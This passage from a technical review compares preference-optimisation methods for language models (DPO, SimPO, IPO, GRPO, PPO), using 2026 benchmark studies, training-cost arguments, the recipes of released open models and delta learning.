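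Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because the two kinds of loss respond differently to a prompt's overall level of score. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both have a score of 3. A pairwise logistic loss pushes them apart with equal strength, 0.5 each. A pointwise loss of the form $-\log \sigma(s_w) - \log \sigma(-s_l)$ pushes the chosen score up with a strength of only 0.05 and the rejected one down with 0.95. Most of this update lowers the prompt's average score instead of improving the ranking, which leaves a model of limited capacity with less capacity for difficult pairs. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard task neither kind of loss works well, which would explain why the gap appeared only at intermediate difficulty. Toy experiments support this account, but it remains a hypothesis.

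Pairwise losses don't control how likely the two responses are overall, so both can become less likely. Xiao and colleagues designed Cal-DPO to fix that, and it beat DPO in their own tests. In this comparison it did worse than DPO after both had been tuned, which is in some tension with the work on likelihood displacement. Controlling the overall likelihood may still be worthwhile in mathematics or safety training, where making the chosen response less likely does real harm.

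Doing some supervised training first mattered more than how much. All the methods reached at least 95% of their full score with about 10% of the supervised data (roughly 20,000 conversations). With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the losses that don't use a reference policy.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) includes reinforcement learning and several model sizes, but with much less tuning. Li did about 240 training runs in 235 GPU-hours, under 2% of the GPU-hours Gorbatovski and colleagues used, though on newer chips. Every method used the same learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The models were Qwen 2.5 chat models, trained on school maths problems from GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of test problems answered correctly, counting only answers in the required format.

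| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (a form of GRPO) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – |

Li stresses that the ranking reverses as models get larger, with SimPO moving from last to first. The format rule accounts for much of this. At 7 billion parameters, a looser rule for finding the answer lowered SimPO's accuracy by 4.9 points, to about 81%, and raised supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9 points, to about 80%. The rule's effect is obvious in an intermediate model with 3 billion parameters, which before training scored 62.9% under the looser rule and 10.7% under the strict one.

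SimPO's poor results in the small models may also be due to its settings. If the shared value of 0.1 was also SimPO's constant $c$, the target margin of 0.5 corresponds to a target lead of 5 in average log-probability per token. In the main runs by Meng and colleagues, the target lead was never above 0.8. But the same settings gave the best result at 7 billion parameters, so they can't fully explain the poor results in the small models.

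At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, but the methods trained on different data. SGRPO sampled new solutions throughout training, DPO used pairs the model had generated beforehand, and supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning was also unreliable, as early checkpoints of two other GRPO variants scored 39.6% and 5.2%. The study has no reinforcement learning results for the two larger models, so it's unclear whether the advantage holds at larger sizes.

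Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, each with five random seeds. None was significantly better than DPO's 49.8% after a correction for the number of comparisons. He concludes that changing the loss is worth about one point, but the data don't rule out a larger effect. ORPO reached 53.9%, which missed the strict threshold for significance, and more runs could make its 4-point lead significant. Giving every method the same settings also doesn't tune them all equally well, as ASFT's 43-point gain demonstrated.

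His most useful result may be that the methods differed little outside the training task. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder set of problems that the models had not trained on, and within 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning. Much of the difference between the methods at this size was therefore specific to the training task, including its answer format.

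Other results from 2026 don't consistently favour either side. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes plans for a separate agent to carry out. The agent succeeded on 21% of tasks after DPO and 18% after GRPO. The paper attributes this to DPO's pairwise loss, which matches the task of choosing between plans, but a 3-point difference in one setting is weak evidence for this explanation. Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most developers because they say it consistently outperforms DPO. The two studies with common training data don't support this. SimPO's lead over DPO in the tuned comparison was within the margin of error on Llama 3.1 8B, and SimPO was far behind in Li's smaller models.

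### What reinforcement learning costs

Raheja and Pochhi estimate that PPO costs 4 to 8 times as much to train as DPO. None of the comparisons between them gave DPO the same budget as PPO. A developer using DPO could spend the savings on labelling more pairs or on a second round of training with fresh samples. In several experiments, a second round helped DPO more than a change of algorithm did. PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is too small to justify the extra cost for a general chat model, but the cost may be worthwhile for competitive programming, where PPO more than doubled the success rate on the hardest problems.

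The memory argument for DPO is weaker when a program can check the answers. GRPO has no value network, and the program replaces the reward model. Li also switched off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference policy. That leaves only the policy, one network fewer than in standard DPO. Generating text still takes a lot of compute. Li used two GPUs for each reinforcement learning run and one for each offline run.

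### DPO in released models

Developers of open models have kept using DPO, often as one of several training stages. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, surveys recent recipes in his lecture. Tülu 3 (2024) used preference labels from a strong language model instead of people, and its developers found that it helped to include some responses from the model being trained. After supervised fine-tuning, SmolLM 3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025) used DPO on reasoning traces, in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

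When training Nemotron 3 (December 2025), NVIDIA combined DPO with BCO, the classification loss for single responses, in one offline stage. The data had been scored by a reward model that writes out its judgement. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with length-normalised DPO on semi-online data, then finished with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so DPO prepared the model for reinforcement learning rather than replacing it.

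### When a weak answer is good enough

Olmo 3's developers chose their pairs using delta learning, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Lambert summarises it, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. One can take the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Model size then determines which response is labelled as preferred, so nobody has to compare individual answers.

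The original paper's title makes a stronger claim, that weak data can yield strong gains. This could happen because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can improve a model that is already better than both. Its ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model checks its arithmetic in 90% of its answers, while the chosen responses do so 60% of the time and the rejected ones 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would pull the model down towards 60%. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the probability of checking by $0.6/0.2 = 3$ and that of not checking by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The products are 2.7 and 0.05, so after rescaling the model checks 98% of the time.

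The formula works the same way for any other difference between the two sources, so if the larger model also writes longer answers, DPO will amplify length too. The calculation assumes that the data cover whatever the policy might write, which may not hold in practice. Tang and colleagues found that a bigger difference in quality didn't make up for responses that were far from the starting policy. Their experiments used small T5 models and different data, so they don't refute delta learning, but they suggest that the quality gap matters most when the responses are already reasonably likely under the policy. The Qwen pairing can't separate the two claims either, because its chosen responses come from a capable model.

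Ivison and colleagues offer some indirect support. Within UltraFeedback, how the responses were rated seemed to matter more than the quality of the models that wrote them. This is evidence that absolute quality isn't decisive, although accurate labels are not the same as a wide gap in quality between responses.

### A solid model or the best one

Lambert thinks DPO suits recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many different teacher models and leave the policy with an uneven distribution. He expects it to help less in cleaner recipes, and says most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He concludes that DPO gives a solid model but not the best one. This agrees with comparisons of offline DPO and PPO, in which PPO usually did better, but agrees less with the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, in which online DPO roughly matched GRPO.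 Offline DPO's disadvantage seems to come mainly from its fixed dataset, which is also the weakness Lambert names. He presents his account of DPO's current role as hypotheses, and they are worth considering mainly because he has built models with both approaches.

The closed laboratories publish too little about their training to show which methods they use. Xu and colleagues said in 2024 that PPO had produced ChatGPT and Claude, but for Claude they cited only the address of its chat site. DPO's low profile at these laboratories could mean that they have dropped it, or that they use it as a routine step before reinforcement learning, as Liquid AI does.
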